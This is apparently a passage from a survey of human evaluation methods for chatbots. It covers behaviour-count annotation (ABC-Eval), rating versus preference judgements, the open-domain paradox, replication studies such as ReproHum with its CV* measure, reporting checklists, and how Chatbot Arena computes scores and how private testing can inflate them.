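Smith and colleagues found that the scores from both single-chatbot methods depended heavily on the day they collected them. They think this happened because different crowdworkers are online on different days, and some rate more generously than others. The same team could therefore have published two different scores for the same chatbot. To avoid this, Smith and colleagues tested all four chatbots at the same time, so that more generous raters would raise all the scores. This problem affects paired methods less, but the team still spread those evaluations over several weeks.

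To see how repeatable the win rates were, the researchers divided the judgements into blocks of 45 minutes of crowdworkers' time. In the size comparison, the standard deviation between blocks was 8 points for paired replies when every turn counted separately. It rose to 24 points when each conversation counted as one win, because each block then contained far fewer results. The 93% win rate came from this least stable way of counting.

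### Counting what a chatbot does

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) proposed ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation) in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Instead of giving a rating such as 3 out of 5 for consistency, which doesn't show what went wrong, annotators read each reply and mark whether it contains particular behaviours. The score is the share of replies that do.

They tested it on four chatbots: BlenderBot 2; a version of BlenderBot that filtered out replies contradicting earlier ones; BART-FiD-RAG, which looked up facts before answering; and Emora, the university's own Alexa Prize winner. They had also considered two chatbots with good published results on single replies, but dropped them after a pilot. One of these, CEM, specialised in empathy. When a student described an ordinary working day, CEM wished the student luck, then gave three more replies saying in different words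 that all would be well or that it was happy for the student. Any one of these replies could pass in a test like ChatEval's, but the students gave CEM's conversations an average of 1.1 out of 5.

For the main study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations of about 30 messages each, far longer than those in ConvAI2. Paid annotators then looked for 16 behaviours, divided into eight tasks so that nobody had to watch for more than four at once.

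| Task | Behaviours to mark | Pay per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Uninterpretable reply | $0.63 |
| Manners | Antisocial reply | $0.44 |
| Talk about itself | States a preference; describes its own life | $0.70 |
| Emotion | Shows empathy; lacks empathy | $1.15 |
| Common sense | Contradicts common knowledge | $0.92 |
| Facts | Uses a fact correctly; gets a fact wrong | $1.96 |
| Memory | Contradicts itself; contradicts the user; repeats itself | $0.87 |
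| Flow | Ignores the user; is irrelevant; follows up; changes the topic | $1.87 |

The results showed developers specific problems to fix. The chatbots, which dated from 2020 and 2021, contradicted common knowledge in about 15 to 20% of their replies and ignored the user in about 10%. Fewer than 1% of replies were impossible to understand.

### Whether counting works better than rating

Finch and colleagues had the same workforce rate the conversations and compare them in pairs, using the eight qualities that Finch and Choi proposed in 2020. Two annotators agreed more often about most of the behaviours than about the ratings or preferences. For overall ratings, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.13 for grammaticality to 0.41 for informativeness.

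The improvement probably comes partly from better definitions and partly from how the team organised the work. Alpha rose from 0.18 in the first pilot, which had up to nine behaviours per task, to 0.49 in the second, which used smaller tasks. Some of that increase came from better-educated annotators, but among annotators with graduate-level education, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. In the main study, annotators also had to practise on three conversations for each task and pass a check. Judges might also agree more about ratings if they practised as much.

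The researchers then asked how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could separate, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons per pair. This table gives the number of statistically significant differences.

| Quality | Paired conversations | Overall ratings | Ratings of each reply | Counted behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional understanding | 0 | 3 | 1 | Empathy 3, lack of empathy 5 |
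| Consistency | 1 | 2 | 2 | Contradicts itself 5, repeats itself 3, contradicts the user 1 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 | 4 | Correct facts 5, wrong facts 6 |
| Relevance | 0 | 2 | 3 | Ignores the user 2, irrelevant 2 |

Counting did best on three of the four qualities, although the test favoured it somewhat. Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 chatbot replies, while 32 comparisons give only 32 verdicts. Replies within a conversation also tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent makes differences look more certain than they are.

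The cost of an evaluation depends on what a researcher wants to know. Marking contradictions and repetition in all 128 conversations would cost about $111, while the 192 paired comparisons cost about $275. For that question, counting is cheaper and more sensitive. But marking the recommended set of behaviours takes about 15 minutes per conversation, while rating all eight qualities takes about three. Finch and colleagues suggest that overall ratings are probably the cheapest robust way to measure general quality, with behaviour counts added to explain the result.

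Behaviour counts can't easily replace an overall judgement. Suppose Alder contradicts itself in 3% of its replies and ignores the user in 12%, while Birch's rates are 6% and 8%. Somebody still has to decide how much each fault matters. Finch and colleagues examined which faults predicted the students' ratings of their own conversations. Contradicting common knowledge was among the strongest predictors of a low rating, and problems with empathy, relevance and consistency also mattered. Handling of facts hardly affected the ratings, even though the rate of wrong facts distinguished the chatbots in all six pairs. The students may not have noticed the errors, so weights based on their ratings would barely penalise a chatbot that misinforms people convincingly.

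Finding suitable annotators was also difficult. The team offered five trial conversations to students, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and selected workers from an annotation company. After two weeks, only the company's workers had finished, because few students took part and few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. The company's workers earned about $20 an hour, twice what the other groups were offered.

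Language models have since made counting these behaviours cheaper. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on nine of them and found it less accurate than people, but often more accurate than programs built for the task. A 2025 study, described below, found that newer models do better, though it used a different set of behaviours.

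### Ratings, preferences and the choice of judges

The Emory team also used its conversations to question the case for pairwise comparison. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) collected judgements from the students who had held the conversations, other students, the annotation company's workers and chatbot developers. They then checked whether the gap between two chatbots was the same size for each group.

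The gaps between chatbots varied less when judges gave ratings than when they gave preferences. Excluding the developers, the gaps rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations with ratings. This is compatible with the daily drift that Smith and colleagues found, because generous judges can raise every chatbot's score without changing the gaps.

The evidence against preferences is weaker. Each group compared fewer pairs than it rated conversations, so chance alone would make the preferences look less stable. There were only three developers, and they saw larger differences between chatbots than any other group did. Language-model judges may do better with preferences than with ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites research in which such judges matched people better when they compared two responses than when they scored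 one.

### When strangers "just chat"

All these methods leave the topic of conversation open, and researchers usually say as little as possible to avoid restricting it. Doğruöz and Skantze, in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, suspected that this produces one narrow kind of conversation. They sorted the first 50 of Google's published Meena conversations by "speech event", the activity the speakers are engaged in, such as gossiping, complaining or making plans. The categories came from a 1996 study in which 48 university students kept a diary of their conversations for a week.

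Two annotators independently labelled 44 of the 50 conversations with Meena as small talk. Among the first 50 conversations between people, 49 were also small talk, so Meena wasn't the cause. Google had connected volunteers at random, without a topic or shared task, and polite strangers make small talk in that situation.

Training data can be just as narrow. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), which uses the same categories to generate more varied conversations, notes that datasets with invented personalities consist mostly of conversations in which people get to know each other. Persona-Chat, the basis of ConvAI2, is one such dataset.

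Small talk is also easier in some ways than other conversation, because speakers can change the subject freely and are too polite to object to an odd reply. But it has its own standards. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of small talk for robots, evaluated replies from three language models on brevity, tone, specificity and coherence. The minimum reply length that helped BlenderBot win its comparisons counts against it on brevity.

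### BlenderBot asked for a favour

Doğruöz and Skantze then tested BlenderBot on 16 kinds of conversation, including small talk. A single tester steered each conversation towards the chosen activity and kept returning to it if BlenderBot strayed from it. The same tester then held 16 conversations with another person, who didn't know the purpose of the study. Five judges read each pair of conversations and rated which partner was more coherent, which sounded more human and which they would prefer to talk to, on a scale from −3 (definitely BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely the person).

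BlenderBot had trouble sticking to the activity. When the tester was too busy to shop and asked it to buy groceries as a favour, it agreed, but then offered to take the tester to its favourite shop to pick out the food. When the tester tried to teach it a recipe for lentil soup, it kept asking about other recipes and finally said it didn't want this one.

The judges nearly always favoured the person. The main exception was persuasion, where the average score for humanness and for preference was exactly 0. Doğruöz and Skantze contrast these results with Facebook's own test, in which judges found BlenderBot more engaging than a person 49% of the time. They suggest that BlenderBot seemed close to human in that test because it consisted mainly of small talk.

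Their own scores don't support that explanation very well.

| Average score in favour of the person | Coherence | Humanness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| The 15 other kinds of conversation | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

BlenderBot lost to the human partner by about as much in small talk as in the other kinds of conversation, so something other than the kind of conversation must explain much of the difference from Facebook's result. The only tester knew which partner was the chatbot, and there was only one human partner and one conversation of each kind. The human partner may also have been a better conversationalist than the Google volunteers in Facebook's comparison. Doğruöz and Skantze call this a small pilot and acknowledge most of these limits. The pilot shows that a new setting can turn a near tie into a clear defeat, but it doesn't show which part of the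 setting was responsible.

### The open-domain paradox

Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) turned this criticism into a general argument in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*. People start a conversation with common ground, the knowledge and expectations they share and know that they share, including their reason for talking. A customer and a travel agent both know what they are there to do, as do two old friends catching up. Human conversation varies because these situations vary, so a researcher who removes the situation to leave the conversation open gets less variety. Skantze and Doğruöz call this the open-domain paradox.

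They also point out that "domain" can mean a topic or an activity. Two people can discuss Paris while recalling a holiday, asking for advice or planning a trip together. A chatbot could talk about hundreds of topics in the Meena test without having to make a plan or settle a disagreement. The test could support a claim that Meena handled any topic, but not that it could hold any kind of conversation.

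On this view, testing chatbots in a single standard setting would measure only how well they perform in that setting, however good the method of judging. Skantze and Doğruöz would prefer evaluators to specify the situation. Evaluators could give the tester and the chatbot the same description of who they are and why they are talking, for example that they have 1,000 dollars and must decide together how to spend it. Skantze and Doğruöz admit that paid testers may not care how imaginary money is spent, and that no description can create the common ground that real friends have. Repeated conversations with the same chatbot or interactions in a simulated world might come closer, but would be harder for another laboratory to reproduce.

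Skantze and Doğruöz go further and doubt that a chatbot for every situation is a sensible goal, since people don't talk about everything with everyone either. They would prefer many chatbots designed for particular contexts. Since then, however, people have come to use the same few general models for all sorts of requests. This makes tests in varied situations more useful, because developers can't know which situations their models will face.

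A standard could include a fixed set of situations, but its designers would have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a chatbot called Alder beats another called Birch in 60% of conversations where the user wants information and in 40% of all others. If 70% of the test consists of requests for information, Alder wins 54% of the conversations. If the test has 16 equally weighted situations and only one is a request for information, Alder wins 41%. Both standards would be reasonable, but Alder would win under the first and Birch under the second.

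### Newer models and longer conversations

Studies with newer models give some support to all three proposals. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Participants chose their own topic, and each message they wrote went to two models at once.

Small talk no longer dominated. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.2% as being about making a decision. People evidently now have an idea of what a chatbot is for, and they mostly use it for that when they have no instructions. The open setting still produced a narrow range of activities, as Skantze and Doğruöz would expect, but the activities were different from before.

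The choice of question affected the outcome more than in Smith and colleagues' paired-reply test, where the three questions gave similar results. Ties made up 10% of participants' overall verdicts but 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Grok 3 ranked second for performing tasks but eighth for communication style. People who ask about football or a recipe rarely learn whether a model is trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues conclude that open conversation works well for measuring overall preference, but that testing trust and safety requires scenarios that raise those issues.

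Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, counted behaviours in specified situations. A language model played the user in 960 conversations with each of four models from 2024, in situations that involved friendship, life coaching, career advice or everyday planning. Three language models, including one of the four under test, marked human-like behaviours in each reply, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. These judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

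The models behaved in a human-like way most often in the friendship conversations, so a test about planning would have understated the behaviour. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the model's first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed them. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,101 people talk with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of these behaviours and the other to show few. People rated the version with many behaviours as more human-like, at 4.0 compared with 3.25 on a five-point scale. The counts therefore reflect something users notice, at least when the difference is large.

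The instructions given to a chatbot are also part of the setting. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges took GPT-4.5 for a person in 75.5% of games when a prompt told it to play a particular character, but in 42.1% without that prompt. A humanness score for GPT-4.5 therefore means little without the prompt used. Small talk was again the judges' most common strategy, in 61% of games.

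None of these studies tested long conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues stopped after five exchanges, and the median conversation in Petrova and colleagues' study had six turns. Both teams name this as a limitation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, similarly criticizes research on human-likeness for relying on text chats with strangers that last a few minutes.

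The little evidence on how conversation length affects results also depends on the method. *DialogueForge* (2025) had language models simulate conversations between a user and a chatbot, and lengthened them from 6 to 12 turns. For every model, fewer of the longer conversations passed UniEval, an automatic test of human-likeness, with a drop of 44% for Llama 3.3 70B. Results changed much less on GTEval, another automatic test, which measures how often a judge can't tell simulated conversations from real ones. Even 12 turns is short for someone who talks with the same chatbot every day, and none of these tests measures whether a chatbot remembers last week's conversation.

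## Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Two evaluation methods may give different results for the same chatbots because they measure different things. But if the same method gives different results when repeated, readers have little reason to trust either result. Repeating an evaluation raises three questions: whether anyone can do it, whether the scores recur, and whether the conclusion recurs. The scores may change while the conclusion holds, as when every chatbot scores lower but their order stays the same.

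Ji and colleagues found that word-overlap metrics ranked ten chatbots in almost the reverse order of human ratings. They collected those ratings twice, and the two sets of scores nearly matched. The chatbots are now obsolete, but the same way of collecting ratings would work with newer ones.

### A chatbot that talks nonsense on purpose

Each crowdworker held six conversations on topics they chose and wrote at least ten messages in each. After each conversation, the worker used a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) to rate seven statements, for example that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot stayed on topic.

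Five of the six partners came from the ten chatbots being tested. The sixth was a deliberately bad chatbot, which picked a random reply from old conversations and replaced some of its words with words from another conversation. When one worker asked whether it liked to swim, it answered "do you live sports are u skin am in a house."

For each worker, the researchers then tested whether the ratings of the bad chatbot were significantly lower than those of the other five. If not (p ≥ 0.05), they discarded all of that worker's ratings. Workers who click at random or give everything top marks will rarely pass, though those who give everything top marks would pass a check that only required them to recognise a good conversation. Workers also don't have to agree with each other, so the check doesn't exclude people for unusual tastes, as Sedoc and Ungar's rule for ChatEval might.

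The check can still remove careful workers. The weakest of the ten chatbots averaged only 29 out of 100, and a worker assigned several weak ones might reasonably have rated them little better than nonsense. With current chatbots, the check is more likely to pass workers who can't tell two good chatbots apart, because almost anyone can distinguish a current chatbot from scrambled text.

The researchers next corrected for strict and lenient workers by standardising each rating:

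standardised score = (rating − worker's average rating) / standard deviation of the worker's ratings

In this made-up example, two workers rate the invented chatbots Alder and Birch.

| Worker | Average rating | Standard deviation | Chatbot | Rating | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 | 10 | Alder | 75 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 40 | 20 | Birch | 60 | 1.0 |

Alder has the higher rating, but Birch impressed its worker more. In the actual study, standardising made little difference, probably because each run had so many workers that strict and lenient ones balanced out. The correlation between the two runs was 0.969 with standardised scores and 0.959 with raw ones. A study with ten judges would benefit more from standardising.

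Finally, the researchers compared each pair of chatbots with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks both chatbots' ratings together and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in ranks at least as large as the one observed. Each conversation produced seven related ratings from one person, so the calculated probabilities were too low if the tests treated those ratings as independent.

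### The same ten chatbots, twice

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 249 | 248 |
| Workers who passed the check | 173 (69%) | 139 (56%) |
| Conversations kept | 1,075 | 838 |

The drop in the pass rate is too large to be chance, so the second group of workers was probably less careful. That makes the correlation of 0.969 more impressive, since the check seems to have kept the extra carelessness out of the scores. Significance tests at the 0.05 level led to the same conclusion for 37 of 45 pairs (82%). In a third run, the researchers told workers what to talk about, and the scores correlated at 0.984 with those of the first run.

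As with the Alexa Prize socialbots, though, large differences in quality made a high correlation easier to get. The same six chatbots took the top six places in both runs, and among those six the correlation drops to about 0.8. The bottom three finished in reverse order the second time. The scores for how robotic the chatbots seemed had a correlation of only 0.646, probably because workers found all ten robotic, which left little difference to rank. Comparing two good current chatbots would be difficult for the same reason.

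Ji and colleagues also ran every test themselves, on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They published their data and code, so another team could repeat the work with different workers. *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* describes a similar procedure for different chatbots, in which screened workers rated their agreement with statements and their scores were standardised and compared using an equivalent rank test. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a related check on conversations about films, in which each rater's batch of ten included one known to be of low quality.

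The method was cheap mainly because the pay was low. Workers received $0.99 for six conversations, and Ji and colleagues report that each conversation took 6.7 minutes on average, so the pay was about $1.50 an hour. Ji and colleagues put the cost of a run at no more than $250. At the $15 an hour that Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues paid, a run would cost about $2,500.

### An outside team repeats a dialogue study

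A team at Tilburg University tried to repeat the study in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), in which Santhanam and Shaikh compared four ways of judging chatbot replies. People saw two turns of a Reddit conversation and four possible replies, three from chatbots and one from a person, and judged how readable and coherent each reply was. They used a six-point scale, a number relative to a standard of 100, a number relative to a standard set by an automatic metric, or a ranking from best to worst.

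In *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022) recruited about 40 new people for each method. This table shows how closely the judges agreed, measured by intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement).

| Method | Readability, original | Readability, repeat | Coherence, original | Coherence, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
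| Relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Relative to a metric | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Braggaar and colleagues list eight findings from the original study, five of which recurred, and conclude that their results generally replicate it. That conclusion is generous, because one of the three findings that did not recur would have mattered most to a reader choosing a method. The original found that numbers given relative to a standard are more reliable than a rating scale, but in the repeat the six-point scale went from the least reliable method to the most reliable, or tied for most reliable. The findings that recurred include that automatic metrics barely correlate with people's judgements and that people new to the task agree more than experienced ones.

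Another failure may come from how the original study converted its data rather than from the judges. In that study, judgements of readability and coherence had correlations of 0.79 and 0.77 with the two methods that use a standard. In the repeat these were 0.06 and 0.24. The original team seems to have converted the numbers to ranks before analysing them, but Braggaar and colleagues couldn't work out how, and several attempts to contact the team didn't help.

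The team also had to retype the original surveys, which were available only as PDF files, and each one took about four hours. The original code for the automatic metrics was missing, and the replacements never gave the same values. Participants took an average of 58 minutes to complete the rating-scale survey, compared with 33 in the original, for unknown reasons. The team was therefore able to repeat the experiment only approximately.

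### From 177 papers to 15

Most human evaluations in language research would be even harder to repeat. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for experiments that several laboratories could run again. They searched papers from a leading conference and a journal for the terms "human evaluation" and "participants", then narrowed down the results.

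| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search, 2018 to 2022 | 177 |
| Contained a suitable human evaluation | 116 |
| Authors answered an email | 45 |
| Authors could supply enough to continue | 20 |
| All the necessary details known for at least one experiment | 15 |

The first cut removed papers that only discussed human evaluation, and studies that needed specialists such as doctors, ran over a long period or required paying judges more than about $2,000. The 13% that Belz and colleagues report is evidently 15 of the remaining 116. It measures how often outsiders could get the details, not how often the details exist, since some of the 71 authors who never replied may have had complete files. Most of those who replied but couldn't help had left the university post where they did the work and hadn't kept the files.

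Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers came with enough public information for anyone to repeat their human evaluations, and 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part.

Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in all but one. Some published figures were wrong, which made systems appear better or worse than they were. A program meant to shuffle the items did not shuffle them. When people failed improvised attention checks, researchers excluded them from further work but kept the judgements they had already made. In another case, researchers used a preferred participant's verdict instead of averaging the verdicts.

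Six experiments is a small sample, but these were among the best documented, and their authors were willing to answer repeated questions, so the others are unlikely to be much better.

The flaws also made it unclear what a repeat would prove, because an exact repeat could reproduce a wrong answer and a corrected one would be a different experiment. Belz and colleagues decided to standardise and correct the experiments first, then have two laboratories run each one and compare the new results with each other.

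Of the 116 papers, 22 were about dialogue, the second most common subject, but only one of the 20 experiments with complete details was about dialogue. That is too few to tell whether dialogue studies are harder to repeat than others.

### How ReproHum measures a repeat

This work was part of ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in many countries. To save money, each laboratory repeated the assessment of only one quality on one dataset. Laboratories given the same experiment weren't allowed to discuss it with each other. They reported their results at ReproNLP, an annual event that was also open to other teams. It began as ReproGen in 2021, and the Tilburg study was part of the 2022 event.

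At first the organisers tried to settle every unclear detail of the original experiments. By 2024 they had abandoned this as infeasible, and they also argued that a sound experiment should be robust to minor differences. When a detail was unclear, the laboratories agreed on a sensible solution through the organisers.

ReproNLP measures how close the numbers are with CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For two scores a and b on a scale that starts at zero, it is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average:

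CV* ≈ 100 × |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2)

A program that writes questions and answers about children's stories scored 4.71 for readability in the original evaluation and 3.85 in the repeat. The scale ran from 1 to 5, so subtracting 1 to make it start at 0 gives 3.71 and 2.85. These scores differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, which gives a CV* of about 26. The organisers call values up to about 10 good, those from 10 to 30 medium and higher values poor.

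By this measure, the two runs by Ji and colleagues did well, with an average CV* of about 7 for the raw scores.

CV* works poorly for small counts. When an experiment that counted repetitions in generated text was rerun, one program went from 0 errors to 9 and another from 0 to 13. Both changes give a CV* of 199, as would a change from 0 to 1.

To check the conclusions, the organisers count how many pairs of systems kept the same order in the repeat. Belz and Thomson (2024) argue in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that this is often what matters most, because readers usually want to know which system is better. But the count leaves out the size of each lead, and with only two systems, a repeat has an even chance of matching by luck. For Ji and colleagues' overall scores, 39 of 45 pairs kept their order.

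### Same ranking, different numbers

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repeats of six experiments.

| What people judged | Average CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase keeps the meaning, laboratory A | 5 | 6 of 6 |
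| Which paraphrase keeps the meaning, laboratory B | 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers about stories | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Which summary is better, laboratory A | 43 | 1 of 1 |
| Which summary is better, laboratory B | 23 | 0 of 1 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains an error | 59 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats kept every pair in the original order. In the experiment comparing summaries, judges ranked those from two programs first or second. The programs' average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original, where lower is better. Laboratory A got 1.27 and 1.33, so the same program won by less. Laboratory B got 1.49 and 1.46, which are closer to the original numbers but put the other program ahead, though the difference is so small that it could be due to chance.

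More often, a repeated evaluation produces different scores but ranks the systems in the same order. *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a test of how fluent three programs' scientific definitions were. Every average fell by at least half a point on a scale from 1 to 4, but the ranking did not change. A second laboratory also found lower scores and the same ranking. A reader could still use the original result to pick the best of the three programs, but could be badly misled by comparing a new program's score with the published averages.

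Two laboratories given the same instructions can also disagree. Of the two that repeated an experiment on explanations of fact-checks in 2024, one found the same order as the original for all three pairs, and the other for only one. Both also tried to recalculate the published scores from the original judges' raw answers, but neither could reproduce them, and their recalculated scores differed from each other.

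Across the 26 evaluations from 2023 to 2025, the average CV* was below 10 for eight, between 10 and 30 for 13, and above 30 for five. Repeat results tended to be closer to the originals when there were more judges, when judges chose between a few options, and when they compared outputs instead of scoring each one. These are only tendencies, because the collection is small and most of the experiments differed in several respects at once. The two worst results both came from asking people to count things, which is a reason for caution about methods such as ABC-Eval. But ABC-Eval annotators answer an easier yes-or-no question about each reply, so the problem may not apply.

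In 2025 the organisers also used language models as judges where human results conflicted. For the definitions with errors, the models ranked the three programs in the same order as the original judges. For the two summarising programs, their results agreed with those of the original study and laboratory A. Belz and colleagues take this as a hint about which result is more typical, and stress that the study that disagrees may have had unusual judges. The hint is useful only if the models don't share a bias with one group of people.

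None of the 26 evaluations tested a chatbot. The closest one assessed summaries of meeting transcripts. Two laboratories repeated it. One found the original order for 18 of 21 pairs, and the other for only 12, which is hardly better than chance. It is therefore still largely unknown how well a typical chatbot evaluation would repeat. ReproHum's grant ended in May 2024, and the organisers expected the 2025 round of ReproNLP to be the last.

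### Datasheets and checklists

The usual remedy is to make researchers record their methods in more detail. Before they began, ReproHum's laboratories each had to complete the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form that records how an experiment is run. This helps another team repeat the experiment, but it can't guarantee the same result, as the two laboratories that disagreed about summaries found.

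Belz and colleagues noticed in 2023 that authors could believe they had covered every item in the datasheet when their descriptions were still too general to follow. They suggest asking an outsider to complete the datasheet from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck. This takes more time but would expose the gaps while the authors still have their files.

Conferences use shorter checklists, which authors complete when they submit a paper. Dhar and colleagues compared two of them with 22 common concerns about evaluation. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checklist covers eight, and the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covers six. On human evaluation, both include questions about the instructions and pay that participants received.

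Many authors still leave such details out. Mei and colleagues read papers from ACL and its sister conferences and found that only 29% gave any information about pay and 35% said where the judges were recruited. Some gaps are legitimate, since researchers who judged the outputs themselves had no pay to report. But Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete the checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers. Their study covers only recent papers, so it can't show whether reporting would be worse without checklists.

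Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the details of a human evaluation. Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their own study into a sample paragraph of about 150 words. However, the paragraph doesn't match the rest of their paper. It gives kappas of 0.25 to 0.3 for agreement on multiple-choice questions, while the methods section gives 0.46 and 0.52. Either version would satisfy a checklist item on reporting agreement, but a reader would need the individual answers to find out which figures are right.

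## Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by users' votes

The closest thing to a common comparison of general-purpose chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. All the major AI companies take part, so unlike ChatEval, the site has never lacked entrants. But its operators publish only a small part of the conversations, and they let companies test many versions of a model privately before one score becomes public.

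### From a vote to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor writes a prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer it as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Lee and colleagues also used. A chatbot scoring 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties, and one scoring 15 points above should win 52%.

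Chatbot Arena opened on 24 April 2023, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in April 2025, and has been called Arena since January 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected 82 million votes, including votes on images and video. By comparison, ChatEval's two best-documented sets had about 46,000 judgements between them.

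Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

### How it meets the four requirements

Arena does best on experimental design, because every text model faces the same blind vote on the same website.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed evaluation set, since each visitor writes a new prompt. Both models in a vote answer the same prompt, and over thousands of votes, models on the site at the same time should get prompts of similar difficulty. But the mix of prompts changes over the years. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that the site retired in 2023 was never tested on the later mix. In a simulation with four models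 and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix changed altered the order of the other three.

Outsiders can see only some of the responses. These are the main releases:

| Date | What the operators released |
|---|---|
| By 2024 | One set of 33,000 conversations and another of 57,477 votes on 64 models |
| 2024 | 100,000 votes with conversations |
| April 2025 | More than 2,000 votes involving a version of Meta's Llama 4 |
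| July 2025 | 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 |
| 2026 | The history of its published leaderboards, with scores but no conversations |

Together, the three large sets and the early one contain about 330,000 votes, or 0.4% of the 82 million. A longer public log covers 1.9 million votes but leaves out the prompts. Zhao and colleagues used the set of 57,477 for their experiment with random votes, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used the later sets and the log to test an assumption behind the ranking.

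The operators have also published their ranking program, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes. An outsider can use it to check the method on a sample, but can't recalculate today's scores without today's votes. This only partly supports the claim in the company's current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), that publishing the program lets anyone audit the leaderboard.

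Chatbot Arena applies the same statistical analysis to every model, but that analysis has changed repeatedly. The site began with Elo ratings, which come from chess, and switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports research in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only if each model had a similar number of comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the company revised how it weights votes to make up for some models appearing less often. In May 2026 it added votes from a different part of the site, where users had been chatting with a single model. A model's score can therefore change even if the model and people's opinion of it stay the same.

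### Private tests

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models the site ranks, and the paper discusses this.

Their main complaint is about models that companies test under code names before release. The researchers collected 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Models don't always identify their makers correctly, so these counts are approximate.

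A company could look at all its private scores and publish only the one for the version it released. If it releases the version with the highest score, the published score is inflated even if every version is equally good. Suppose a company tests ten versions, all with a true score of 1200. Chance affects who votes and what they ask, so the measured scores range from 1183 to 1216, with an average of 1200. The company releases the version that scored 1216 and publishes that score. A rival with an equally good model and only one test would publish 1200 on average.

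The expected gain depends on how many versions the company tests and how widely their scores vary:

expected gain = standard deviation of the scores × expected maximum of K standard normal values

K is the number of versions. The expected maximum is 0 for one version, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how much developers can gain this way.

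| Versions tested | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points | Gain if it is 65 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 37 |
| 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 27 | 20 | 130 |

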